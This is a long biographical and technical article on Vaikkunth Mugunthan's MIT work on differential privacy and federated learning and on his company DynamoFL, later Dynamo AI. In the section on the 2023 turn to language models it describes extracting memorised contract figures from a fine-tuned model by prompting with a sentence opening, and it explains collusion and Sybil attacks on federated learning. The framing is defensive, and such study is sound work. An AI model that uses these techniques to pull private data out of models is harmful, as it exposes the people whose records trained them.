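# Vaikkunth Mugunthan: from federated learning research at MIT to chief executive of Dynamo AI

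## Education at MIT and the problem of learning from private data

Vaikkunth Mugunthan is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Dynamo AI, a company that sells tests and guardrails for language models to banks and other regulated businesses. A guardrail checks what goes into or comes out of a model against a stated policy. He founded the company in 2021 with Christian Lau, who also earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The company went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, whose *Dynamo AI* page still listed Mugunthan as a founder and chief executive in June 2026.

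Mugunthan's training was in the privacy of data used in statistics and machine learning. He earned a master's degree in 2019 and a doctorate in 2022, both from MIT, according to MIT News. MIT's libraries list Lalana Kagal, a principal research scientist at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), as adviser on both his master's thesis and his doctoral thesis, *A Practical Approach to Federated Learning* (2022). Mugunthan credits Kagal with encouraging him to apply to MIT. Her group still works on federated learning. *Enabling privacy-preserving AI training on everyday devices* (Zewe, 2026) reports a method from the group that speeds up federated learning by about 81 percent.

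He also took a minor at Harvard during the doctorate, which he mentions in MIT CSAIL's *DynamoFL*, a profile of the company (then called DynamoFL) by the laboratory's industry programme. The minor's subject and dates are less certain. The Org's *Vaikkunth Mugunthan*, an unsourced career listing, gives them as privacy, fairness and law, from 2019 to 2020.

### Differential privacy and the master's thesis

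According to the same profile, Mugunthan's first interest as a graduate student was theoretical privacy. The master's thesis is entirely about differential privacy, a framework that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006.

Statistics can reveal private facts about people even when nobody publishes a name. Suppose a clinic reports on Monday that 40 of its patients have HIV, and on Tuesday that 41 do. Anyone who knows that one particular man registered in between, and that nothing else changed, can work out that he has HIV. Differential privacy adds random noise to the answer before the clinic releases it, and quantifies the protection this provides. According to the Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* page, the guarantee is that the algorithm's behaviour "hardly changes when a single individual joins or leaves the dataset".

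The formal definition makes "hardly" precise. Take any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and let M be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published answer. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

So no answer can be more than e^ε times as likely with the man's record as without it, where ε is the privacy-loss parameter. The same limit holds in reverse, because the two datasets are interchangeable. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and an onlooker can learn almost nothing from the published answer about whether the man is in the data. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. At ε = 8, which *PrivacyFL* (Mugunthan, Peraire-Bueno and Kagal, 2020) later tried in experiments, it is nearly 3,000, a very weak formal guarantee.

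The usual way to meet the definition is to add noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its spread, or scale, is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that any one record can change the true answer. For a count of patients, Δ is 1, so the clinic needs noise with a typical size of 1 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 0.1. A smaller ε therefore means more noise, which strengthens privacy but makes the count less accurate.

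Mugunthan (2019), in *Improving the adaptability of differential privacy*, addressed two industry complaints about this method. One was that it is rigid, because once the clinic has set ε, it cannot adjust anything else about the Laplace curve. Mugunthan proposed two families of noise with more parameters. The first, an asymmetric Laplace distribution, treats upward and downward errors differently, which could suit a hospital that would rather overestimate the beds it needs than run short.

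The second is a generalised truncated Laplace distribution, which cuts off the long tails so that very large errors cannot happen. Truncated noise cannot meet the strict definition of differential privacy. If the noise can never exceed 10, a published figure of 50.5 could come from a true count of 41 but not from 40, so anyone who sees it can tell which of the two is right. Truncated noise therefore has to rely on a looser definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality to cover such rare cases. Mugunthan reported that the truncated noise performs better than the best Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the usual choice under the looser definition. He also argued that the new mechanisms add the optimal amount of noise, though he made this result conditional on technical lemmas.

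The other complaint was that nobody knows what ε should be. The definition gives the meaning of each value but no way to choose one. Mugunthan set out a method for calculating ε, and an upper bound on it, from constraints that the data holder states in advance. He used tools including Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity falls far from its average, given only its variance.

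Chebyshev's inequality can turn an accuracy requirement into a value of ε. In this example, the clinic wants its count to be off by 20 or more at most 5 percent of the time. Laplace noise for a count has variance 2/ε², so the inequality puts the chance of an error that large at no more than 2/(400ε²). Setting this bound equal to 0.05 gives an ε of about 0.32, and any larger ε is guaranteed to meet the target. The exact formula for the Laplace distribution shows that an ε of 0.15 would be enough, which is considerably more private. Chebyshev's inequality gives a looser bound, but it works for any distribution with a known variance, which makes it useful for designing new noise distributions.

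### The JPMorgan internship

All of this assumes that one organisation holds the data and wants to publish something about it. Mugunthan's work changed direction when he encountered cases where several organisations hold data and none is allowed to hand it over.

Mugunthan says the change began at a poster session that CSAIL's industry programme organised. The session led to a summer internship at JPMorgan, where he first came across federated learning, which lets several data holders train one shared model while each keeps its own data. "A lot of companies had started using it," he told MIT CSAIL, and he wanted to work on something with "a real-world use". MIT CSAIL's *Dynamo AI* (2024) repeats the story in almost the same words, so it adds no independent support.

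Neither profile dates the internship, but The Org puts it in 2019, and a paper from that year supports the date. At NeurIPS 2019, a large machine-learning conference, Mugunthan and colleagues presented *SMPAI*, a protocol for private federated learning, and he gave both MIT and J.P. Morgan AI Research as his affiliations. His co-authors Antigoni Polychroniadou and Tucker Balch worked at the bank's research group, and David Byrd divided his time between it and Georgia Tech. The team tested the protocol on ABIDES, a simulator first built for financial markets. The internship was therefore very likely in summer 2019, the same year as his master's thesis. He also seems to have kept working on the theory, since half of the protocol is differential privacy.

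### One round of federated learning

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want a model that spots brain tumours in scans. Each has too few patients, or patients too much alike, to train a good one alone, and privacy law or caution keeps them from pooling their scans. In federated learning the hospitals are the clients, and a central server coordinates them. A model is a long list of numbers called weights. It is enough to follow one of them, say the weight that sets how much the width of a dark patch counts towards a diagnosis. A round then goes like this:

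1. The server picks the clients for the round, here all three, and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans. The weight comes out as 2 at hospital A, 3 at B and 7 at C.
3. The hospitals send these weights to the server. The scans stay where they are.
4. The server averages the weights, (2 + 3 + 7)/3 = 4, and sends the new shared model back to everyone.

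The next round starts from 4, and the process repeats until the weights settle or the hospitals decide to stop. Real systems often give more influence to clients with more data, but the principle is the same.

Keeping the scans in their hospitals does not solve the privacy problem, because weights carry traces of the data that produced them. Researchers have shown attacks that use a model's weights to work out whether a given person's record was in the training set, and others that reconstruct parts of the data. In the round above, the server receives all three hospitals' weights unencrypted, so its operator could try such attacks on each hospital separately.

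### Hiding the weights, and what the total still reveals

Secure multiparty computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Mugunthan and colleagues use the example of employees who want to know their average salary without telling anyone what they earn. The version Mugunthan's team used for federated learning builds on a protocol by Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google.

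Before training starts, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number using Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard technique that works even if the server carries all the messages. Suppose A and B share 35, A and C share 50, and B and C share 20. In each pair, the first hospital adds the secret number to its weight and the second subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps round at 100, as a clock does at 12.

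| Hospital | True weight | Calculation | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 35 + 50 | 87 |
| B | 3 | 3 − 35 + 20 = −12 | 88 |
| C | 7 | 7 − 50 − 20 = −63 | 37 |

The server receives 87, 88 and 37, which look random and reveal nothing about any one hospital. Every secret is added once and subtracted once, so the secrets cancel in the sum. The three numbers add up to 212, which wraps round to 12, the true total. Dividing by three gives the correct average of 4, so no accuracy is lost. The method assumes that everyone follows the protocol, even if they try to learn about the others. It does not protect against a hospital that sends false weights to spoil the model.

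The total itself can still reveal a client's weight. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues promise only that the parties learn nothing "except what is learnable from the aggregate value". With three hospitals, the server sends the average, 4, to all of them, so each knows that the total is 12. If A and B share their weights, 2 and 3, they can subtract both from 12 to get 7, which is exactly C's weight. They can do this without breaking any encryption or departing from the protocol. The same subtraction works for any number of clients if all but one cooperate.

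Such a pact is easy to imagine among three hospitals but seems far-fetched among 5,000 phones. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022) describes an easier way to get the same result. A dishonest server can fill a round with devices it has compromised, or fake ones it simulates, leaving only one honest client. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and the honest client cannot easily detect it.

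### Adding noise to the weights

Cryptography cannot fix this, because the result everyone wants is what leaks the information. The result itself has to be slightly inaccurate, and differential privacy is a way to introduce a measured amount of error. Each hospital adds noise to its weight before masking it.

The amount of noise again depends on how far one record can move the answer. Mugunthan and colleagues studied logistic regression and took a bound on this movement from earlier work. For a single client, the bound is 2/(k × α), where k is the number of records and α is a training setting that keeps the weights small. If hospital C has 1,000 patients and sets α to 0.01, one patient can shift the weight by at most 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a typical size of 2. A hospital with 10,000 patients would need only a tenth as much noise, since each patient has less effect on its model.

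If C draws noise of −2, it contributes 5 instead of 7. A and B can still collude and subtract everything they put in, including their own noise, but they now get 5 and cannot work out C's exact weight. They do learn roughly what the weight is, and therefore something about C's patients as a group. The noise protects each individual patient, whose effect on the weight is at most 0.2 and is hidden by noise ten times that size.

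Mugunthan and colleagues overstated the protection when they wrote that a system with both layers is "fully private". Differential privacy comes in degrees, and with a large ε the colluding hospitals would recover C's weight almost exactly. Repeated rounds weaken the protection further because each one releases a new average based on the same patients. The losses can add up, so ten rounds at ε = 0.1 may lose as much privacy as one round at ε = 1. Adding more noise to compensate moves the shared average away from its true value of 4, and a hospital has no reason to take part if the model it gets back is worse than one it could have trained alone.

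## Doctoral research on making federated learning private and efficient

Mugunthan's doctoral thesis of May 2022, *A Practical Approach to Federated Learning*, addresses the privacy and training problems that stop organisations from using the method. Privacy is a problem because attackers can extract information about a client's data from the model it sends. Training is difficult because sending models back and forth takes considerable resources, clients' data differ, and a single shared model may suit some clients badly. The thesis covers techniques for both problems and two systems he developed. PrivacyFL is a simulator for trying out a collaboration before anyone commits to it. He describes DynamoFL, which shares its name with the company he founded in 2021, as "an easy-to-use production-level system". Between 2019 and 2022 he also published papers on both kinds of problem with colleagues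 at MIT and JPMorgan.

### PrivacyFL

Mugunthan, Anton Peraire-Bueno and Kagal wrote PrivacyFL, a Python program that runs on a single computer. A hospital considering joining a federation, for example, can use it to estimate whether the shared model will outperform one it trains alone and how long each round will take.

A simulated round follows the usual steps, and clients add noise and masks to the weights they send to the server. Each client also keeps a copy of its own weights without noise or masks. When the shared model comes back, the client compares it with this unaltered model on the same test data. This is the right comparison because a hospital that stays out of the federation has no need to add noise. If the shared weights are close enough to its own, the client can leave, and the server notifies the others.

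The user sets the number of clients and each client's ε and amount of data. The user can also set the delay on each connection, choose among three noise distributions, and switch the noise, the masks and early departure on or off separately. With some changes to the code, the clients can send their masked weights directly to each other, without a server.

In one test, Mugunthan and colleagues simulated clients in New York, Boston and Singapore, with delays to the server of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 seconds. In the second round, Boston waited 4.306 seconds for the shared model. The server's request took 2 seconds to reach Singapore, the reply took 2 seconds to come back, and the new model took another 0.3 seconds to reach Boston. Training took only about a hundredth of a second. Singapore left after that round, which the simulator allowed because the shared weights had come close to Singapore's own.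 Boston's wait then fell to 0.909 seconds, roughly three trips of 0.3 seconds. The other two clients lost the use of Singapore's data, but the test measured only time, so it does not show how that affected their accuracy.

### What one strict client costs the others

Mugunthan and colleagues also described a group whose members want different levels of privacy. Clients 1 and 2 have 150 records each and accept ε = 1. Client 3 has 250 records but requires ε = 0.1. Clients 1 and 2 have to decide whether to train with Client 3, only with each other, or alone.

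The noise formula gives a rough idea of what is at stake. For logistic regression, the noise on each weight of the averaged model has the scale

2/(n × k × α × ε),

where α is the same training setting as in the formula for a single hospital, k is now the size of the smallest dataset, and n is the number of clients. Averaging over n clients divides the effect of any one record by n. The paper gives no α for this case, so the figures below assume 0.01.

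| Who takes part | Calculation | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Clients 1 and 2, at ε = 1 | 2/(2 × 150 × 0.01 × 1) | 0.67 |
| All three, at ε = 0.1 | 2/(3 × 150 × 0.01 × 0.1) | 4.44 |

Adding a third client cuts the noise by a third, but the stricter ε multiplies it by ten, so the noise ends up almost seven times as large. Client 3's extra records do not reduce the noise, because k is the size of the smallest dataset. At ε = 0.1, it would take 20 clients with at least 150 records each to bring the noise back to 0.67. Mugunthan and colleagues also included a compromise in which each client follows its own ε, so only Client 3 adds the heavier noise.

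A smaller ε corresponds to more noise, as the formula shows, but they wrote the opposite when describing another experiment. Their results agree with the formula because accuracy rose with ε, although it differed little between ε = 1 and ε = 8.

The experiments were small. In several of them, each client gained only 30 images of handwritten digits per round, and everything ran on a laptop. The simulator also relied on clients following the protocol. The team left larger datasets and clients that break the protocol to future work.

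### Noise that colluding clients cannot subtract

PrivacyFL has an option to keep the noise small by having each client add only a share of it, so that the shares add up to a single draw from the Laplace distribution. But clients can follow the protocol and still collude. If all the clients except one do so, they can subtract their own shares, leaving only one share of noise to hide the honest client's weight.

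Mugunthan worked on this problem with Antigoni Polychroniadou, David Byrd and Tucker Balch, his colleagues from the JPMorgan internship. In their solution, which they first presented in *SMPAI* in 2019, clients add noise that they cannot read. Each client sends every other client two encrypted noise values. The recipient adds one of the two to its weight, and the sender does not find out which. The colluding clients therefore know two candidates for each noise value but cannot tell which to subtract.

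Mugunthan and colleagues tried two versions on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The first added enough noise to make each client's weights private on their own, while the second added only enough to make the total private. With 150 clients at ε = 0.1, accuracy was 54.8 percent in the first version and 89.09 percent in the second, against 89.1 percent with no noise. The researchers called these results preliminary, but the second version lost almost no accuracy, while the first lost about 34 percentage points.

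The same four researchers developed the idea further in 2022, this time with Byrd as lead author. (In between, Byrd and Polychroniadou had written a related paper without Mugunthan, *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (2020).) Byrd and colleagues gave a security proof and simulated 5,000 clients. They calculated that after an attack by all but one of n clients, the noise left on the honest client's weight is n − 1 times larger than under earlier protocols. This overstates the improvement, because some of the n − 1 noise terms are positive and some are negative, so they partly cancel. With 5,000 clients, the standard deviation of the sum of 4,999 independent terms is about 71 times that of one term, which is still a large improvement.

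The simulated conditions were also easier than real ones. Each client drew 200 records at random from the same pool of about 34,000 census records, so the average record was held by roughly 30 clients at once. The datasets of real banks or phones have much less in common. The protocol also assumes that no client drops out partway through a round, but phones often do.

### BlockFLow and clients that cheat

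None of this stops a client from deliberately sending a bad model. *BlockFLow* (Mugunthan, Rahman and Kagal, 2020) addresses that problem. All three authors were at MIT, and JPMorgan had no part in the paper.

BlockFLow has no central server. Each client adds noise to its model and shares it with all the others, who test it on their own data and score it from 0 to 1. A program on the Ethereum blockchain collects the scores. Every client pays a deposit in cryptocurrency at the start, and the program refunds more of it to clients with better overall scores. A client's overall score depends on how good its model is and how honestly it scored the others.

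Suppose two of five clients collude and give each other's models a perfect 1.0. The three honest clients score one of these models at 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72. The program takes the median of the five scores, which is 0.72, so the colluders have barely raised it. Their score of 1.0 differs from the median by 0.28. BlockFLow converts a difference d into a mark of (0.5 − d)/(0.5 + d), which gives them a mark of about 0.28. Before a final rescaling, a client's overall score cannot be higher than its worst mark, so the colluders have also hurt their own scores.

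In experiments with 50 clients, colluders received lower overall scores than honest clients, as did clients that had trained on random data or on data with the labels reversed. The method works only if the dishonest clients are a minority, because a majority could set the median. It also requires a lot of computation because each client tests every other client's model, which takes 2,450 tests per round with 50 clients and 9,900 with 100.

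Scoring also limits how well BlockFLow can protect privacy. Clients have to see a model to score it, so the system cannot mask the weights from them and relies on noise alone. Mugunthan and colleagues acknowledged that a client with little data or computing power could contribute honestly and still lose money.

### FedLTN

The papers on privacy and cheating mostly used logistic regression, whose models take little bandwidth to send. Neural networks are much bigger. ResNet18, a common image classifier, takes up about 45 megabytes, and federated learning may require sending it to and from each client hundreds of times.

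Pruning shrinks a network by removing parts of it, usually the weights closest to zero. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018 that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could do just as well if trained by itself. They called this the lottery ticket hypothesis and the small network the winning ticket. To find it, researchers usually train the large network for a while, remove the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values (known as rewinding) and repeat.

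*LotteryFL* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to federated learning. Each client prunes the model using its own data, so it ends up with a small network suited to that data. Clients and the server exchange only the remaining weights. But pruning was slow, taking around 2,000 rounds to remove half of the weights, according to *FedLTN* (Mugunthan, Lin and colleagues, 2022). A client pruned the model only if it passed an accuracy test before any local training, and averaging on the server had often made the model worse for that client. To allow any pruning, LotteryFL set the pass mark at 50 percent on a task with two possible answers, which is what guessing would score.

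FedLTN made several changes:

- Clients train the model before they test and prune it. It is then more likely to pass, and clients with different data remove different weights.
- There is no rewinding, so the surviving weights keep their trained values. The authors' reasoning was that averaging over many clients already prevents the overfitting that a reset would otherwise help with.
- Each client keeps its own batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to match the data. These layers never go to the server.
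- The server pushes each update a little further in the direction of the previous ones, which speeds up training.
- In an optional first stage called Jump-Start, clients train and lightly prune alone. The best of their models becomes everyone's starting point, which saves the traffic of the early rounds.

In *Supplementary Material for FedLTN* (2022), a small network with 90 percent of its weights removed reached 73.0 percent accuracy without the reset, known as rewinding, and 64.3 percent with it.

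The main experiments used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, another set of photographs. With ten clients on CIFAR-10, FedLTN averaged 82.6 percent accuracy with 90 percent of the weights removed, while LotteryFL averaged 75.8 percent with 50 percent removed. FedAvg, which averages models without pruning, was 9.8 points behind FedLTN.

The best-known figures come from an MIT News article, *Collaborative machine learning that preserves privacy* (Zewe, 2022). In one experiment, FedLTN produced a 5-megabyte model that was as accurate as a 45-megabyte model from a traditional method. These sizes match ResNet18 with and without 90 percent pruning, so the traditional method was presumably FedAvg. In another test, FedLTN needed 4,500 megabytes of traffic to train a model, while an unnamed "state-of-the-art technique" needed 12,000. The paper itself reports similar ratios,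 with FedLTN using 2.3 times less traffic than LotteryFL and 3 times less than FedAvg. With Jump-Start, FedLTN used 4.7 times less than LotteryFL and 6 times less than FedAvg.

The test conditions favoured FedLTN over FedAvg. Each client had 50 training images from two classes, and the researchers tested it on the same two. A personalised model has to tell only those two classes apart, while FedAvg's single model has to work for clients with different pairs. With the small network, FedAvg scored 50 percent, no better than guessing. LotteryFL is a fairer comparison because it personalises too. When both methods removed 90 percent of the small network's weights, FedLTN led by only 73.0 to 70.6 percent, and the worst-off client scored 57.5 percent under each. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, FedLTN scored 66.95 percent, compared with 61.45 for LotteryFL and 60.95 for FedAvg.

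FedLTN therefore looks like a real advance, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest. The experiments also did not use the noise or masks that protect privacy in Mugunthan's other papers, so they do not show whether a heavily pruned model would stay accurate with them.

MIT News credited the paper to Mugunthan and Kagal, but it has six authors, including Christian Lau, Mugunthan's co-founder. Mugunthan and Lin contributed equally.

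### The DynamoFL system and later research

Mugunthan told MIT CSAIL that the DynamoFL system started as the last chapter of his thesis. He wanted a "plug and play" tool that companies would find easy to use, and he hired a contractor to build a simple prototype and some components that would work with his algorithm. He called the system "production-level", but a simple prototype falls short of that, and it is unclear from the profile how far the system had come by the time he finished the thesis. In September 2022, four months after the thesis, Zewe reported that Mugunthan was still working to integrate FedLTN into the company's product.

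*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) lists FedLTN after two related methods, LotteryFL and CELL, and credits it with pruning without rewinding. *SpaFL* (2024), which presents a later method for training sparse models with less communication, also cites it. Neither citation shows that anyone uses FedLTN.

In *FedHypeVAE*, a paper on sharing medical data, Gupta and Sethi (2026) still list privacy leaks from model updates as a central risk of federated learning. They add that existing defences, including secure aggregation and differential privacy, often make models less accurate as protection gets stronger. The same trade-off affected clients 1 and 2 in PrivacyFL.

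Kagal's group has since taken a different approach to efficiency. In *FTTE*, Tenison, Murphy and colleagues (2025) designed a system for devices such as sensors and smartwatches, many of which do not have enough memory to train a whole network. (Irene Tenison, the lead author, had worked with Mugunthan on a federated learning paper in 2022.) Before training starts, the server finds out how much memory the weakest device has. It then picks the set of weights that should improve accuracy the most within that limit. Every device trains this set, and the other weights stay fixed.

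FTTE also deals with the delay that held up Boston in the PrivacyFL test, where the others got their results sooner only because Singapore left. Slow devices can stay in FTTE because the server collects updates as they arrive and averages them once it has enough. It multiplies each update by 1/(1 + age × variance), where variance measures how far the update is from the current model. An update with an age of 3 and a variance of 0.5 gets 0.4 times the weight of a fresh one.

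Tenison and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated clients, half of them slow. On CIFAR-10, FTTE took 705 communication steps to reach 73.1 percent accuracy. FedAvg took 5,000, and FedBuff, an earlier method that also avoids waiting for every client, took 1,497. Averaged over the experiments, FTTE used 80 percent less memory on the device than FedAvg and sent 69 percent less data. The team did not compare FTTE with FedLTN, so the results do not show which is better. The two methods also have different aims, since FedLTN gives each client its own network and FTTE trains one set of weights for all clients. Zewe reported in April 2026 that Kagal's group planned to study how to adapt FTTE to individual devices.

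## Founding DynamoFL and selling private training to companies, 2021 to 2023

Mugunthan founded the company DynamoFL in 2021, while he was still a doctoral student. By his account, the business grew out of the last chapter of his thesis, so he must have worked on both at the same time.

According to MIT CSAIL's December 2022 profile of the company, Mugunthan was first encouraged by the publication of the PrivacyFL paper. He then paid a contractor to build the prototype, partly to find out whether he had the technical skills for the product he had in mind. When that went well, he teamed up with Lau, whom he knew from MIT.

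He also took job offers as a sign of demand. Several companies had seen his simulator and other work and wanted him to help build their own federated learning programs, which gave him "the confidence that I was one of the experts in the field". The profile places these offers around his graduation, after the company was founded, so they probably confirmed his decision to start it more than they prompted it. They also show demand for his skills more than for a packaged product, since a company that hires its own expert may not need to buy the product.

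DynamoFL joined the winter 2022 group at Y Combinator, which invests in young companies and coaches them for about three months. Lau was finishing his doctorate at the time, and Mugunthan finished his a few months later.

### What Christian Lau brought

Lau's own research was in computer hardware. *A Manufacturing Methodology for Carbon Nanotube-based Digital Systems* (Lau, 2022) described a working microprocessor with transistors made from carbon nanotubes, cylinders of carbon one or two nanometres wide. Nanotubes could make chips far more energy-efficient than silicon does, but production leaves defects that nobody can fully control. Lau and his colleagues developed manufacturing steps and circuit designs that work despite the defects. Their processor had more than 14,000 transistors, compared with 178 in the largest earlier nanotube system, and could run ordinary compiled programs. Lau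 also tested the transistors' reliability in a commercial chip facility.

Lau's thesis is not about privacy or machine learning, but it thanks Mugunthan among friends and colleagues "outside of my direct research work". Lau's link to federated learning is the FedLTN paper, which he co-wrote.

Samsung Next, one of the company's investors, called both founders "world-class researchers in the field of federated learning" in *Why we invested in DynamoFL, a federated learning platform for AI*. In a press release, DynamoFL (2023) said that both had spent the previous six years researching privacy-focused AI. That fits Mugunthan, but Lau spent his five years at MIT mainly on nanotubes. (MIT News once dated Lau's doctorate to 2020, the year he received his master's degree.) Lau did have experience of turning a laboratory technique into something that worked under industrial conditions. That may have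 been useful to a company whose product had to run on other firms' machines, though the 2022 profile does not describe how the founders divided the work.

### The seed round and the first product

Nexus Venture Partners, which invests in business software and in Indian technology companies, led DynamoFL's seed round in 2022. Samsung Next, which also invested, says the round was $4.1 million, while DynamoFL later said it was $4.2 million. MIT CSAIL reports that the company was valued at $35 million before Mugunthan finished his doctorate, but does not say who set the valuation. If it came from the seed round and included the new money, the investors bought about 12 percent of the company.

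DynamoFL's investors were backing a federated learning platform that gave each client its own version of the shared model. Each version was meant to do well on the common task and especially well on that client's data. Samsung Next wrote that no competitor offered this. That may have been true of commercial products, but the research idea was not new, since LotteryFL had already produced personalised models in 2020.

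Mugunthan explained the product to MIT CSAIL with the example of a bank that wants to train a chatbot on customer data from several countries. Privacy laws make it hard to combine that data. With DynamoFL's platform, the bank's servers in each country would act as the clients, and customers' records would stay where they were.

His other example was self-driving cars, where the main obstacle is moving the data. A car's cameras and sensors may produce terabytes of data an hour, too much to send to the manufacturer. If each car is a client, it only has to exchange the model with the manufacturer.

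The saving depends on the size of the model and how often it is sent. A terabyte is more than 20,000 times the size of the 45-megabyte network in the FedLTN experiments, but a driving model could be much larger than that network. Sending a 10-gigabyte model to the car and back in every round would use a terabyte of data in 50 rounds. That would still be a large saving for a car that records for hundreds of hours.

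FedLTN had been shown to work only on labelled data, but raw video does not come with labels marking which shapes are pedestrians. Zewe reported in September 2022 that Mugunthan considered unlabelled data a greater challenge.

Both examples were potential uses. MIT CSAIL named no bank or carmaker that had adopted the product, but it said that large companies were testing it. Mugunthan had found "a good number of client leads" by presenting at one of the laboratory's industry conferences, and the company adapted the product to those clients' needs. On 20 September 2022, the technology news site TechCrunch covered the company in Kyle Wiggers's article *DynamoFL aims to bring privacy-preserving AI to more industries*.

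### Whether federated learning guarantees legal compliance

MIT CSAIL also wrote that DynamoFL let companies share a model with their data sources, even internationally, "with guaranteed legal compliance". The wording is the laboratory's rather than Mugunthan's, and it comes from a "member success case study". DynamoFL belonged to the laboratory's own startup programme, so the claim is closer to advertising than to a legal opinion.

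Mugunthan's research contradicts that claim, since he and his colleagues had warned in the PrivacyFL paper that weights can leak training data. If the bank's model retains information from customers' records, sending it abroad may also send some of their personal data.

Whether it does so in the legal sense depends on the model. European regulators addressed the question two years after the profile, when they interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which was already in force in 2022. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) comes from the European Data Protection Board, whose job is to keep the law's application consistent across countries. According to the board, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it has to meet two conditions:

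- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not, is insignificant too.

Both conditions cover all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities judge each case separately, using the company's documentation, which can include evidence that the model resists known attacks. A chatbot that reveals a customer's account number when someone phrases a question the right way would fail.

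The board's reasoning about AI models in general also applies to the weights that clients exchange during training. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) warns against assuming that these exchanges or the finished model are anonymous. *AI and federated learning*, a guide to drug development from the law firm Hogan Lovells, likewise treats the anonymity of model updates as a question to be decided case by case.

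The bank also needs a legal basis for using its customers' data, even on a server in their own country. One possible basis is legitimate interest, which the EDPB says may include, for example, developing a conversational agent to assist users. The bank would still have to show that it could not reach its goal in a less intrusive way, and that its customers' rights did not outweigh its interest. Federated learning may help with the first requirement, because it avoids copying everyone's records to one place, but it does not settle whether the customers' rights outweigh the bank's interest.

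Federated learning has legal benefits but does not guarantee compliance. Raw data stays under the control of the organisation that collected it, so there is no central store to steal from. Hogan Lovells adds that sending only combined updates across borders minimises exposure to the rules on international transfers, though it does not say that the rules no longer apply.

Mugunthan (2024) wrote in *DynamoFL Evolves to Dynamo AI* that when DynamoFL deployed federated learning for customers, data export laws also required it to test the models for leaks and reverse engineering. He added that the whole process had to be open to audit and explainable to regulators.

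### The turn to language models in 2023

By August 2023 the company was selling mainly to businesses that wanted to train large language models on their internal documents. Federated learning had become one of three modules that customers could buy separately; the others were differential privacy and a set of privacy tests. The company was therefore already moving beyond federated learning, although MIT CSAIL dates that move to late 2023 and early 2024.

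The company emphasised the risk of memorisation, in which a language model retains passages from its training data. For example, an insurer might fine-tune an existing model by training it further on the insurer's own contracts, one of which states that Hartwell Shipping pays an annual premium of $412,000. Training teaches the model to predict each word from the words before it. General patterns of English and insurance law help it predict most of that sentence, but it can predict $412,000 reliably only by retaining the number. An employee with no right to see the contract might later type "Hartwell Shipping pays an annual premium of" and get the true figure.

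DynamoFL said its researchers had easily extracted private contract values and sensitive details about senior executives from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The announcement gives no success rate and does not describe the fine-tuning data, so it shows that such leaks can happen but not how often a typical business should expect them.

The company offered ready-made tests for this kind of extraction and automatic compliance documentation. It did not explain in the announcement how the tests worked, but the basic approach is simple. The insurer could give the model the openings of 1,000 contracts from its training data and 1,000 similar contracts that were not in that data. If the model completed 40 premiums correctly in the first group and none in the second, it must have memorised some of them. If the test finds no memorised premiums, the result is harder to interpret, because a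 different prompt might still extract one.

Differential privacy, applied during training, can limit what a model leaks, whatever prompts people try later. SiliconANGLE's *DynamoFL raises $15.1M to tackle language model data leaks* (2023) describes it as altering records so that they are useless if they leak. The usual method for neural networks adds noise to the training steps instead of altering the records.

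In one training step, each of 1,000 sentences pushes a given weight up or down, and the training program caps each push at 1. The program adds up the pushes, then adds noise with a typical size of 5. If 600 sentences share a pattern and each pushes the weight up by 0.5, they contribute 300, and the noise hardly matters. The Hartwell sentence can contribute at most 1, which the noise hides. The model therefore learns how contracts usually read but has trouble retaining one client's premium.

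This protection weakens when a secret appears more than once. If 20 of the sentences mention the Hartwell premium, together they can push the weight by 20, and noise of 5 no longer hides them. Company files often contain many copies of the same contract, so the insurer would have to remove duplicates first or add more noise. SiliconANGLE wrote that differential privacy protects data "without compromising the machine learning development workflow", but did not mention that extra noise usually makes the model less accurate.

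Federated learning changes where training happens but does not by itself prevent memorisation. A model trained in three offices can memorise a premium just as one trained in a single data centre can. SiliconANGLE gives the example of a retailer with sales logs in three separate systems, which could train a model without copying all the logs to one place. Because the retailer owns all the data, it gains mostly convenience and lower data transfer costs.

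### The Series A and the customers

On 16 August 2023 DynamoFL announced that it had raised $15.1 million in a Series A round led by Canapi Ventures and Nexus, bringing its total funding to $19.3 million. Canapi specialises in financial technology and introduces the companies it backs to a network of banks, so it was useful to a business that wanted banks as customers. The individual investors included Vojtech Jina, who led work on privacy-preserving machine learning at Apple, and Tolga Erbay, Dropbox's head of governance, risk and compliance.

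Lele reported in *DynamoFL raises $15.1 mn to scale compliance-focused GenAI solutions* that the money was mainly for hiring machine-learning scientists and privacy experts. According to SiliconANGLE, the company planned to hire 18 new employees by the end of the year. It also intended to help Indian financial firms prepare for the Digital India Act, a law the Indian government was then planning.

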